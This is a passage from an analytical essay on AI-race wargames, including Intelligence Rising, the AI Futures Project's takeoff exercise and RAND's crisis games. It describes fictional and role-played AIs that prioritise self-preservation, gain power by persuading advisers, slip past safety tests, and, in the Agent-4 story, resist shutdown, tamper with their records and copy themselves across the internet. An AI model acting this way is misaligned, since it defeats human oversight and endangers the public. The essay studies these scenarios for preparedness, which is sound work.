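Governments reacted late. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or nearing radically transformative AI. Global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, could fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

### How often a game ended well

Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many of the 43 games ended well. They describe trouble in the closing turns as "unfortunately common" but say a handful of games made them more hopeful.

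In games that ended well, the players recognised the problem early, built up trust over several turns and then signed agreements with strict verification. It also helped if each side promised to leave the other's system of government alone, because a state that expects to lose its independence has little reason not to attack. In almost every game somebody championed AI safety, which often helped but was never enough by itself.

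Some groups paused development to check the safety work before anyone had reached AGI, and this often prevented a catastrophe. This is consistent with the finding that no team delayed deployment, because the pauses that helped apparently came before any team had a finished system to give up. Even the well-prepared groups usually had to roll the dice at the end.

Without a tally of outcomes, it is impossible to tell how much cooperation helped. It might have doubled a small chance of survival or made survival likely. The facilitators also decided how safe each system was, and they believed in cooperation, so some of its apparent benefit may come from their rulings.

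### What the rules decide in advance

Several of the study's findings are at least partly features of the game. The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments acted early. Governments fell behind in most games, but this only shows that the players failed to avoid an outcome that the rules made the default. Similarly, the study reports that China can nationalise its AI companies more easily than the United States can, but the rules require an American team that tries to do so to pass an additional check, which represents opposition in Congress or a lawsuit from the company. That assumption is plausible, but the 43 games don't test it.

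The technology tree is the largest assumption of this kind. It solves a problem that troubled the Army's designers at Carlisle by specifying in the rules what AI can do and what has to come first. Players who know little about AI can see what they are racing towards, and the facilitator doesn't have to invent the future during the session. However, this means the designers decided in advance what AI can become. Bad dice rolls can delay a team, but no branch of the tree represents a world in which research stalls for good. The tree also ends at about the level where an intelligence explosion might begin. The facilitator could allow products that players proposed from outside the tree, but play was then limited by what the facilitator could imagine.

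The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly for drama and partly because nobody can role-play the politics of 2100. Avin and colleagues listed this sped-up timeline as a limitation and told players about it in every debrief. By 2024 the designers had concluded, "to our chagrin", that the fast version was closer to the truth than their own estimates had been. This is evidence in the tree's favour, but only on the pace of its early levels. The game's ending depends on the top of the tree, which nobody could yet check.

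The players also brought assumptions. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games were held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Most players were American or European, and they generally portrayed China as steadier than the United States and at least as careful about safety. The three facilitators, all based in Britain or America, say they have become more accepting of the idea that China might "win" the race. But they had mostly watched Westerners play Chinese leaders, much as Americans had played the Japanese at Newport, and they acknowledge that a confident portrayal may not be accurate.

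The refusal to delay deployment is harder to attribute to the rules, because the players were offered that option directly and many of them knew the dangers. Even so, a player who holds back near the end of a four-hour session may be giving up the chance to win, and one who gambles and loses has only lost a game, whereas an executive would face the real consequences, possibly including death. The finding suggests that people who understand a risk can still talk themselves into taking it when a rival is close, but it is little evidence of how often a real company would.

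### The designers' defence

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. The same three people designed the game, ran it, interpreted it and wrote the paper, and they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They ruled on similar actions in slightly different ways, which makes their games harder to compare, and they regularly exchanged lessons, so their recollections are not independent. They also admit that the game gives too small a part to start-ups, which produced many of the advances of those years. OpenAI appears mainly through Microsoft, its investor. They would like other teams to build and run their own games so that everyone can compare results.

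Avin and colleagues argue that some problems can't be studied well without role play. They say it suits situations in which the outcome depends on several parties with conflicting aims, nobody knows all the options, and the changes may be too large to extrapolate from the past. They cite experiments by the forecasting researchers Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did very badly when they only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. When people took the roles and negotiated with one another, their decisions matched the real ones much more often. The researchers could measure this because they knew how the conflicts had turned out, which nobody yet knows for a race to AGI.

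A more modest defence of Intelligence Rising is that it is mainly for teaching. One of its stated purposes is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, and Gruetzemacher told TIME that he wanted players to leave with a "more visceral sense" of how quickly things could go wrong. The facilitators believe that one session can change players' views a great deal, and are running surveys and interviews to test this. Even if the surveys confirm it, teachers who use the game will still need to say which parts of the lesson came from the players' choices and which from the rules, because, as TIME points out, the expectation that powerful AI is near and probably dangerous is built into the game.

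Governments have tried similar exercises. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, started a series of planning meetings in the White House Situation Room to prepare for AGI. Participants included officials from the Defense, State, Energy and Commerce departments. Sullivan told TIME that they tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves and played them out against each other to see how the race might develop. The details are classified, and he would not say how the exercises ended.

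## The AI Futures Project exercise: playing through the takeoff itself

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit research group, runs a tabletop exercise that begins close to where Intelligence Rising usually ends. At the start, a company already has an AI about as good as its best engineers, and the players act out the months in which that AI helps build better AIs. Of the publicly described games, this one comes closest to simulating a hard takeoff.

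The exercise developed alongside *AI 2027*, a detailed story that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. In the story, a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its AI to speed up AI research, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The story has two endings, one of which is a disaster for humanity. In the other, OpenBrain learns that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and shuts the model down.

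AI 2027, the project's story, draws on roughly 25 tabletop exercises. Someone writing such a story alone has to decide how China's leaders respond to news that an American company has automated its research, and may have them do whatever the plot needs. Games can help because the person playing those leaders has their own aims and may do something the writer never considered.

The published story has since also influenced the game, because it sets the game's pace. More than 200 people, including experts and policymakers, have played, according to a profile of the project by SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals. Two hundred people would fill 25 sessions of eight, so many of them may have played before the story came out.

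### How a session runs

The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance has advertised a session of the exercise whose scenario starts in January 2028. The event page, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, lists roles for the US government, China, the press and public, the AIs, and the leading AI company, whose managers and safety team are separate roles. The armed forces have no separate role, so whoever plays a government presumably decides what its military does.

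The facilitator, whom the Montréal organisers call "Reality", plays the rest of the world, decides what happens when players dispute an action, and rolls dice if the result is uncertain. Players are supposed to do what the person or organisation they represent would do, given what it knows and wants. This gives them less reason to gamble in the last turn than the victory conditions of Intelligence Rising do, although they may still want a good story.

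Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. A session of three or four hours therefore fits six to eight turns, which cover between six months and two years. Some sessions last longer. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's essay about a different game, one player recalled an AI Futures session of more than six hours.

These turns are much shorter than the two-year turns of Intelligence Rising, and the range lets a facilitator slow the game down when more is happening. A cabinet can learn of a breakthrough in one turn, argue about it in the next and find out in the third that it is too late to act. But a month is about seven times as long as Vinge's 100 hours, so a takeoff that fast could begin and end before the players' next turn. The exercise simulates a takeoff lasting months, which is at the slow end of what people usually mean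 by a hard takeoff.

The president and the AI also get the same half hour to plan their month, even though the AI is supposed to think far faster. The designers at Carlisle would have given the AI's side more time. In this exercise, the facilitator has to represent the AI's speed by letting it accomplish more in a turn.

### Playing the AI

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes playing the AI. He sat at a conference table with about a dozen people, some with a background in AI and others in national security. The players in the roles of the US president and his chief of staff sat opposite him, and the man on his left represented everybody who works on AI safety.

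His first job was to roll dice for the AI's values. The organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make an AI system reliably behave as its makers want, so the first powerful systems might or might not share human values. Adler rolled an AI that was not evil but would put preserving itself ahead of doing what was right for humanity if it had to choose. It then became more capable each round, including at training its own successors.

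Rolling for the AI's goals makes the humans' problem much harder. If the AI were hostile in every game, experienced players would try to switch it off on the first turn. When the roll can give it good goals, bad goals or a mixture, switching it off may mean giving up a loyal and extremely useful assistant while a rival keeps theirs. The humans have to judge the AI by what it does and by what their safety tests find. A person doesn't need to be a genius to play an AI whose goals are hidden, since party games with a secret traitor depend on the same skill.

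Adler acknowledged that he was not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. Role play can partly get around this. The AI's player can announce that the AI talks a minister into something, without having to write the speech, and the facilitator can take the AI's ability into account when deciding whether the minister gives in. This lets the AI be more persuasive than the person playing it, but the facilitator has to guess how persuasive a superhuman speaker would be. A comment on the megagame essay suggests having an online audience play the AI instead, much as the Carlisle workshop proposed crowdsourcing its AI team's moves.

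A single player can also make the AIs more united than they would be. A company may run a vast number of copies of its model, and these could misunderstand one another in ways that one person speaking for all of them would not. In one session the AI player addressed this by having AIs with different instructions come into conflict. An outside critic thought there were still far too few factions, since thousands or millions of copies might have different goals if their users gave them different instructions. The defence was that computing power is very unevenly distributed. In that game OpenAI's copies all worked from essentially the same instructions. They made up 20% of the world's AIs at first and more than half at one point, and the five largest factions controlled about 90% of the computing power and money. The world could therefore be simplified to a handful of important AIs and many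 minor ones. This is reasonable if copies with the same instructions act together, an assumption the game relies on.

### Two cautious governments

A participant has described that session and an earlier one, without saying who else was there or which part he played. In the earlier session, the US government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

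In the later session, "Optimal China", the Chinese government had the same qualities and regarded both an AI-caused catastrophe and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The players representing the AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved more or less as they expected their real counterparts to, and this time the AIs won easily.

The participant attributed this to China having much less leverage. When the United States proposed a pause, everybody knew that if the talks failed, it could use its greater computing power to keep racing and probably win, at some risk that the AI would take over. China was therefore happy to sign almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. Even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support a Chinese counterproposal.

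A Chinese government that wanted a pause had no such alternative. Even if it was ahead of the Americans on safety and put all its resources into catching up in computing power, it would have nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about the risk of a takeover.

This is ordinary bargaining logic, plausible even without a game, but it depends on what the Americans believe. If a president thought that racing would probably end with the AI in charge, he too would have a poor alternative to a deal, and he would value a Chinese offer to stop highly. China's best chance might then be to convince Washington of the danger, perhaps by sharing evidence from its own safety research. "Optimal China" made that difficult from the start by having the other players act as their real counterparts were expected to.

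Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, and wanted to try again with a China that pressed for a deal early. China had little time to do that, because the game began about nine months before superintelligence. With each turn covering one to three months, it had three to nine turns to change the mind of a government that was winning. A late start favours whichever side is already ahead, so a game that began two years earlier might have gone differently.

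### How the AIs won

The AIs in "Optimal China" gained much of their power by giving advice. Once they were capable enough, every strategically important person needed an AI adviser, and the AIs used any quarrel between humans to advance their own goals. The participant concluded that an AI could in effect take over fairly early in the game, when it was very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. The officers at Carlisle nearly lost a wargame by trusting GPT-4o, even though it wasn't working against them.

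This AI strongly wanted power but kept to some ethical limits. The American companies missed the problem because they tested mainly for flagrant misconduct, which the AI would not have committed anyway. Such an AI can do harm even if it follows its rules. The players used the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave, as the rule book for their fictional AI. People who had been listening to the AI for months could rewrite such a document to suit its values, and the AI could then pursue those values while obeying its instructions.

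The rule book also affected a struggle for power inside one of the American companies. To the extent that the AI wanted to obey the rule book, it put principles such as human rights first and its system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) second. Physical control of the computers and the ability to write the prompt therefore became important. This detail is useful for a military audience because soldiers already know how to guard a building and control who enters it.

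At another point, conventional missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan more important, since each month's output from its chip factories was now a larger share of what was left. If the world had 100 units of computing power and Taiwan added three a month, destroying 60 units would raise Taiwan's monthly output from 3% of the total to 7.5%. A planner who attacks data centres to slow an AI race may therefore start a fight over the factories that could replace the lost chips. This holds whether or not superintelligence is possible, as long as the factories survive.

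The result about persuasion is less certain. The participant wasn't sure real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. In a role play, a minister gives in to an AI's argument because a player or the facilitator thinks a minister would, and nobody at the table has heard a superhuman argument. If the facilitator had made ministers more stubborn, the AIs might have needed a different plan or more time.

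### What two sessions can show

Two sessions are too few to separate the effect of the cautious government from other influences. Each AI player drew goals for his AI, and a different draw could have made the AI easier or harder to live with. The dice may also have fallen differently, and one AI player may have been better than the other.

The AI Futures Project controlled its changes more carefully in a later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The story keeps the original dates because changing too many things at once would make the effects harder to follow.

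In the new story, Agent-4 expects the company to discover its real goals, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy and allies with China's leading AI. The US government orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model to test each other. Human scientists can't tell from the results which model to believe, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records. The president orders Agent-4 terminated anyway. Agent-4 then spreads copies of itself across the internet and offers its help to the leaders of several dozen countries, warning that the United States means to make their countries permanent client states.

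The president in the story gives the order because the plot requires it, but in the exercise the player acting as president has half an hour to decide, with a chief of staff beside him and a company telling him that China is about to pull ahead. In the American-led game, Brazil was too afraid of the United States to support China's counterproposal. A player representing Brazil might find Agent-4's offer attractive because of that same fear.

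"Optimal China" suggested one way a company's safety tests could miss a dangerous AI. A company could check its real tests for that weakness without knowing how often the game ends that way. The American-led session is weaker evidence for a pause, because the pause worked once, in a game where the strongest government wanted one and was good at arranging it. A more determined cheater or a less capable president might have wrecked the same agreement.

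### A takeoff in the rules

The designers expect a fast takeoff and have built one into the exercise, which is the obvious objection to it. In Adler's session, AI abilities were to advance at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Players could try to stop the research by agreement or by force, but it would not stall on its own. Critics of *AI 2027* have called self-improvement a heavy assumption that the text does little to justify, and the game makes the same assumption. Earlier sessions also helped shape *AI 2027*, which then set the pace for later ones, so a session that resembles the story is not independent evidence for it.

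The organisers reply in part that the dates were never a firm prediction. When the story came out, 2027 was the year the team thought superhuman AI was most likely to arrive (the mode of their forecast). It was not the median, the date by which they gave superhuman AI an even chance of arriving. The two can be years apart if a forecaster thinks AI might come soon but might also take decades. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a commentary from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, makes the same distinction and adds that, as far as its author knew, nobody associated with the story expected events to move as fast as it depicts.

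The AI Futures Project argues that much of the later story would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, because events depend more on the speed of the takeoff than on its date. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks 2027 is too early, but it also means that the whole story depends on a fast takeoff, which is disputed. On that point, the team says only that it still finds a fast takeoff "highly plausible".

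A game's scenario only has to be plausible. Adler presents his session as a way to explore what would happen if AI developed that quickly, and a staff can prepare for an event without believing it is likely. The faculty at Newport did not have to prove that Japan would go to war before they gamed a war with it. The assumption does harm only if players conclude from the game that a fast takeoff is likely.

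The facilitator's rulings are a more serious problem, because they help decide who wins. The player who recalled the six-hour session had also tried The Endgame, the game discussed in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*. The Endgame has about 40 players and took an hour and a half, but the player thought he or she had learned about as much from it. In both games, the player wanted a simulation that could respond accurately to creative strategies, and felt limited by how little time the game master had for each ruling.

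The Endgame did not track resources at all. The essay proposes to fix this by giving each faction fixed amounts of resources such as computing power, talent and money, which would limit what it can do. The game master would then have fewer rulings to make, but would still have to judge persuasion and deceit.

The assumption about speed would be easier to deal with. The AI player already rolls for the AI's goals, so the facilitator could secretly roll for the pace of progress too. The players would not know whether they had nine months or nine years, or whether the research was about to stall. Some sessions would have no takeoff, and players who had wrecked their country's economy to prevent one would have to justify that decision in the debrief.

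## RAND's games about a race between states to AGI

In RAND's main series of games about AGI, about a dozen people play the US president's senior security advisers. Nobody plays the AI or China. The players hear that something alarming has happened and have two hours to agree on what the president should do. RAND has run hundreds of these sessions. In two of the scenarios, the players hear that China may be about to overtake the United States in AI.

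### The Day After method

RAND calls these sessions Day After games. Its researchers first used the method to study the spread of nuclear weapons and later applied it to cybersecurity. They ran the same short game many times with people from Washington's policy community to find out which opinions were likely to dominate debate there.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND runs the version about AGI. RAND picks 10 to 16 people for their careers and knowledge, and they don't have to prepare. They usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level body that advises the president in an emergency. Each player represents a department's interests but doesn't have to imitate its real head. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.

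The first turn opens with an expert briefing the players on invented intelligence reports and news about the crisis, and the players ask questions. The facilitator then leads them through their goals, the courses of action their staffs have supposedly drawn up, and what each might lead to. The players then settle on their advice to the president. In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse but sometimes just changes in an unexpected way, and the players repeat the steps. The facilitator then asks how their first recommendations look in hindsight.

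Some sessions end with a backcast, in which the players discuss what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage. Having just spent two hours dealing with the crisis, they may find it easier to say what preparations they would have wanted.

Notetakers record the judgements on which the players' advice depended, the capabilities the players wished the government had, and the playbooks they wanted (response plans written and tested before a crisis). They also record unstated needs. If a committee spends half its time asking who launched an attack, the notetaker can list faster attribution as a missing capability. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs and publish a report.

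RAND sets each crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and tells the players that politics, alliances and known weaknesses are otherwise much as they are today, so officials can use what they know about their own departments instead of learning about a fictional world. This assumption fits a takeoff less well. RAND's committee has only human advisers, but a government that close to AGI might already rely on AI for much of its analysis, as leaders did in the AI Futures Project's "Optimal China" session.

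RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players' decisions also have little effect on the story. A committee that recommends an attack will hear much the same second briefing as one that recommends talks. By the usual definition, a Day After game is barely a wargame. But the fixed script gives it one advantage over Intelligence Rising. When two RAND committees give different advice, the difference can't come from an umpire's rulings, though a facilitator may still steer the discussion.

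### Making policy in a crisis

Smith and colleagues argue that AGI could have enormous effects, but that nobody can predict them precisely enough for the government to rely mainly on policies made in advance. They expect American policy to develop in response to crises and specific incidents. The government can still prepare without knowing which crisis will come, and the games are meant to show what it should prepare.

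The first part of the argument is persuasive, and the apparently slow start of Congress's AGI steering committee supports it. In a hard takeoff, a government wouldn't have time to learn from one crisis before the next. It would have to base its playbooks on imaginary ones, which is a good reason to run games like these.

By October 2025 the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven of RAND. That is about 13 or 14 players per session if each lasted two hours. RAND now reports hundreds of sessions on its page *"Day After" AGI Games*. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 sessions that took place in Europe or used European scenarios. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) also describes sessions using the same method in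 Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior serving government officials played cabinet members.

RAND can repeat its games far more easily than a war college can, but it has mostly done so to hear from different kinds of people, not to test one change at a time. Smith and colleagues think varied experience is especially valuable when nobody knows what form a crisis will take. The results are more like those of a survey than an experiment, and because the players hear one another's answers, six sessions of 12 people provide far less independent evidence than 72 separate interviews. RAND plans to look for trends once it has enough runs of a scenario to judge which policies are best.

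RAND pays for the work from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who all fund work on AI risk. RAND says donors don't influence its findings. The scenarios are a more obvious source of bias. Every session begins with an AI crisis less than two years away, so the sessions can't show how likely one is, and Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

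### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the game Two Moonshots. The players first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company tells the government that it has passed a performance threshold it claims represents AGI, and asks for direct support.

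The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. A 12-month deadline implies that the technology is close, but a report of a party decision is evidence of what Beijing wants, not of what its engineers can do. A company that wants government support has a reason to exaggerate. The players wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself, at home and abroad, and to have a framework for working with AI companies before it urgently needed one.

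Players also debated what was holding the companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they identified ways to give AI laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or classified data. These measures would help if the companies were short of money, electricity or data, but would do much less if the obstacle was an unsolved research problem. Most new power stations also take more than a year to build, so looser energy regulations would do little to help meet a 12-month deadline.

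The players' advice depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. If AI doubles in ability every eight months, a country six months behind will always have about 60% of the leader's ability, which is uncomfortable but probably not fatal. But suppose the first doubling takes eight months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as might happen in an intelligence explosion. After 15 months, the leader's AI has doubled four times and the follower's only once, so a six-month lead may become permanent.

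Players who believed in such an advantage took more seriously measures that might help American AI but make relations with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Others thought the safety risks mattered more and would have given up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

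A player who expects a hard takeoff could argue for or against racing. An intelligence explosion might give the winner a permanent lead, which is a reason to race, but it might also produce an AI that the winner can't control, and then coming first would be worth very little. The case for beating China therefore assumes both that the lead will last and that the winner will keep control of its own AI.

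The players also disagreed about how much time they had, even though they had the same briefing, partly because they defined AGI differently. Someone who thinks AGI means AI that matches people at intellectual work might expect the company's announcement to be followed by years of testing and gradual adoption. Someone whose definition emphasises how quickly such a system could become superhuman might think the government has only weeks.

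Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. That is understandable if the deadline is real, but those procedures include checks that might show the company was wrong. A president who skipped them could start a confrontation with China over a company's mistaken sales claims.

The game had no Chinese team, so it could not test whether Beijing would accept the understanding that some players wanted. It does show that Americans may at least argue about such a deal, unlike those in "Optimal China". However, many of RAND's players had thought about AI policy before the game.

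### Cyber Surprise

Cyber Surprise begins when American intelligence discovers that China has built an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse computer code, write it and repair its weaknesses. As LING MAO comes into use, China repairs its systems at unprecedented speed, and the United States starts to lose its longstanding access to Chinese networks.

Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling disruption to its networks just before a major typhoon, which threatens its chip production. The evidence points towards Beijing but is not conclusive. The Chinese state may have ordered the attacks, an AI may be acting beyond its operators' control, or somebody else may be taking advantage of the confusion.

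RAND ran six sessions in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, the players were strikingly willing to escalate. Many argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access before it was lost. Others raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it".

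That phrase is familiar from nuclear strategy, where a commander whose missiles might not survive an enemy's first strike is under pressure to fire them early. Access to a computer network can create similar pressure, because waiting, which is usually the cautious choice in a crisis, gives the other side time to cut it off. If the Americans have 100 ways into Chinese networks and LING MAO closes ten a day, a committee that waits five days for better evidence has 50 left, and after ten days it has none.

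The reasoning has several weaknesses. A country that repairs its own software is defending itself, and an American programme to do the same would look just as threatening to Beijing. An attack also costs the saboteurs their access, because the defenders will look for the way in and close it. Unless the saboteurs destroyed every copy of LING MAO, China could restore it from a backup. And if the AI was acting without orders, sabotage would antagonise the government whose help the Americans needed most.

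Stealing the Chinese software instead would give the United States a copy it could use to repair its own networks. But the Americans would have to trust a rival's software with their banks and power stations, or spend time checking it. The Chinese might also mistake the theft for the start of an attack, because spies and saboteurs break into networks in much the same way.

The players were probably more willing to recommend escalation, such as sabotage, because nobody in the room could retaliate for China and the session ended after the second turn. But runners-up in Intelligence Rising also attacked, even though their victims could retaliate, so it is less likely that the temptation came only from RAND's format. Both games still told their players that they were in a race and might lose it.

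The players knew too little about LING MAO and lacked reliable information about how far comparable American models had progressed. Losing access might be a temporary setback if an American company was a month from building its own LING MAO, but the players had more reason to fear a lasting change in the balance of power if it was years away. The government could find this out from American companies before any crisis, and the answer might make an attack seem less urgent. The players also asked for playbooks on protecting infrastructure, managing economic disruption and working with allies.

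LING MAO only has to be much better than people at one kind of work, not an AGI, so the scenario is useful even to a planner who thinks superintelligence is impossible. RAND also included the scenario in a later review of 26 games, *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, because an AI may have been attacking on its own.

### The race at home

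In another scenario, China tries to slow American AI by turning the American public against it. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions between June 2025 and April 2026. China runs an influence campaign that exploits anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then moves on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. They thought the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, so they wanted to treat public trust as a matter of national security. Their explanation is plausible, but the campaign's success was written into the scenario.

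A government can also create unrest by trying to win the race. In the sessions behind RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, players feared that adopting AI fast enough to keep up with China could put people out of work faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could help them. Slowing down might let China pull ahead, and the players found no easy answer. This dilemma matters most in a soft takeoff, since a hard one might be over before many employers had replaced workers with AI.

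### Tsunami and Breakwater

Tsunami, a separate RAND game, follows how states act and deal with each other while they develop AGI and as they deploy it. The announcement that ends Two Moonshots would come partway through Tsunami. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes national leaders who have to bring AGI into their societies while they deal with economic, military and cultural challenges, unlike a Day After committee, which reacts to one crisis and gives advice.

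This longer view matters to the argument about first-mover advantage, because a country might reach AGI first and then gain little if its army doesn't trust the system or its voters won't accept it. A rival that arrived later could catch up by adopting its own AGI faster. Two Moonshots players could only guess how much this would matter. The speed of adoption might matter much less in an intelligence explosion, because the leader could keep improving its AI inside a few data centres before the rest of the country had adopted anything.

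RAND drew lessons about how nations might behave from both the design and the play of Tsunami, and broader lessons about designing games on policy problems. Designing such a game is informative in itself, because the designers must decide what AGI would do to an economy or an army before anyone can play. Those decisions also limit what anyone can learn from playing. For example, if the designers make AGI immediately useful to armies, players will probably treat it as a weapon. RAND presents the game as a way to explore the uncertainties and begin to understand how AGI might affect geopolitics.

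Breakwater, a newer game, explores when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's AI progress, a temptation that also appeared in Cyber Surprise, and what would make the competition more or less stable. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), it also examines how players' beliefs about how and when AI will develop affect the risks they take. Two Moonshots had already suggested that such beliefs matter a great deal. RAND describes the early results as initial observations and hypotheses. In the simplest model in RAND's game-theory paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the competitors end up sabotaging each other, though whether the threat of sabotage could prevent a race is a separate dispute.

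### How well the games fit a hard takeoff

Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise test how officials react to news of a breakthrough. They don't simulate the self-improvement that might follow, so the players never have to deal with an AI that becomes more capable during their discussion. In Two Moonshots, the company's announcement could be the first day of an intelligence explosion or an attempt to get public money, and the session ends before anyone finds out.

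RAND's games avoid the problem that made most of the devices at Carlisle fail, because the AI appears only in the briefings and nobody has to imitate a mind better than their own. Officials would probably learn about the early stages of a real takeoff in much the same way, from summaries of technical claims that most of them couldn't check.

The meetings also run at a more realistic speed than the turns in Intelligence Rising or the AI Futures exercise, since an hour of play represents roughly an hour of a real meeting. A committee of busy, unprepared people with an incomplete briefing and too little time may be quite close to what a president would get.

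The time between meetings is less realistic for a hard takeoff. The crisis in Cyber Surprise develops over a week, which is longer than the entire hard takeoff Vinge imagined. A committee that met at the start of such a takeoff and again a week later would miss almost all of it. RAND could shorten the interval to a few hours, but it would then have to invent what a rapidly improving AI had done in the meantime for the second briefing.

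The format also leaves out how the players' advice would be carried out. If they recommend shutting down a data centre, nobody has to find the person with the authority to do it, get past the company's lawyers or deal with an AI that has already copied itself elsewhere. Officials might have time to correct such failures in a crisis that lasts months, but if it lasts only days, a delay in carrying out the first order could matter more than whether that order was right.

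A committee's wish for a playbook is likewise evidence that its members felt unprepared, but it doesn't show that a playbook would have helped. RAND could find out more by writing one, giving it to half of its future committees and running the same scenario with all of them. It is better placed to do this than a war college with a game the size of Global 21, because its games use a fixed script and run in two-hour sessions.

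## RAND's games about AI that has escaped control

RAND has used the same short committee game to study loss of control, when people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. In its Robot Insurgency scenario, the players respond to a deadly attack without knowing who is behind it, then learn that the attackers are AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of actions with little human involvement. RAND ran the game four times over two months, starting in spring 2025.

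### The scenario

When the committee first meets, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have broken into self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. An invented intelligence report describes similar attacks around the world. The players can consider military options against the countries under suspicion, or shut down digital systems in case AI agents are involved.

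The second meeting is set a week later. The players learn that AI agents did carry out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and have started taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

The agents in the scenario spread but do not improve themselves, so the game is not about a takeoff. A hard takeoff could still put a government in the same position, with people dying and no clear idea of the cause.

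The players presumably knew they had come to an exercise about AGI, so they had a reason to suspect an AI before they saw any evidence. That gave them an advantage over a real cabinet, whose advisers would probably think of a familiar enemy first.

### Who played

The table in the report by Smith and colleagues divides the players by experience:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
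| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the last run. Seven of the 17 were principals, the most senior category. Smith and colleagues write that all four groups included principals, but their table lists none in the third run. Nine of the 12 players in that run were junior analysts, so it is mostly evidence of how young researchers imagine a cabinet would behave.

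Comparing the third and fourth runs could have shown whether officials and analysts handle such a crisis differently, but Smith and colleagues report only how many groups raised each point, not which ones. The findings common to all four runs are therefore the most useful, since both the officials and the junior analysts reached them. These findings are not fully independent, because the team made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion.

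### Why the players needed to know who did it

All four groups tried to work out who was responsible, because their advice depended on it. The players regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war. They would have responded forcefully and tried to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players might have needed a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would have needed China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

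The players thought these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China to cooperate closely on computer security. If the committee guessed wrong, it might start a war with the country whose help it needed most, or share its plans with the attacker.

Some of the responses conflict with each other much more sharply than others. The players wanted China's cooperation against both terrorists and a rogue AI, so the most urgent diplomatic question was whether China was responsible. Investigators might rule China out well before they could identify the culprit.

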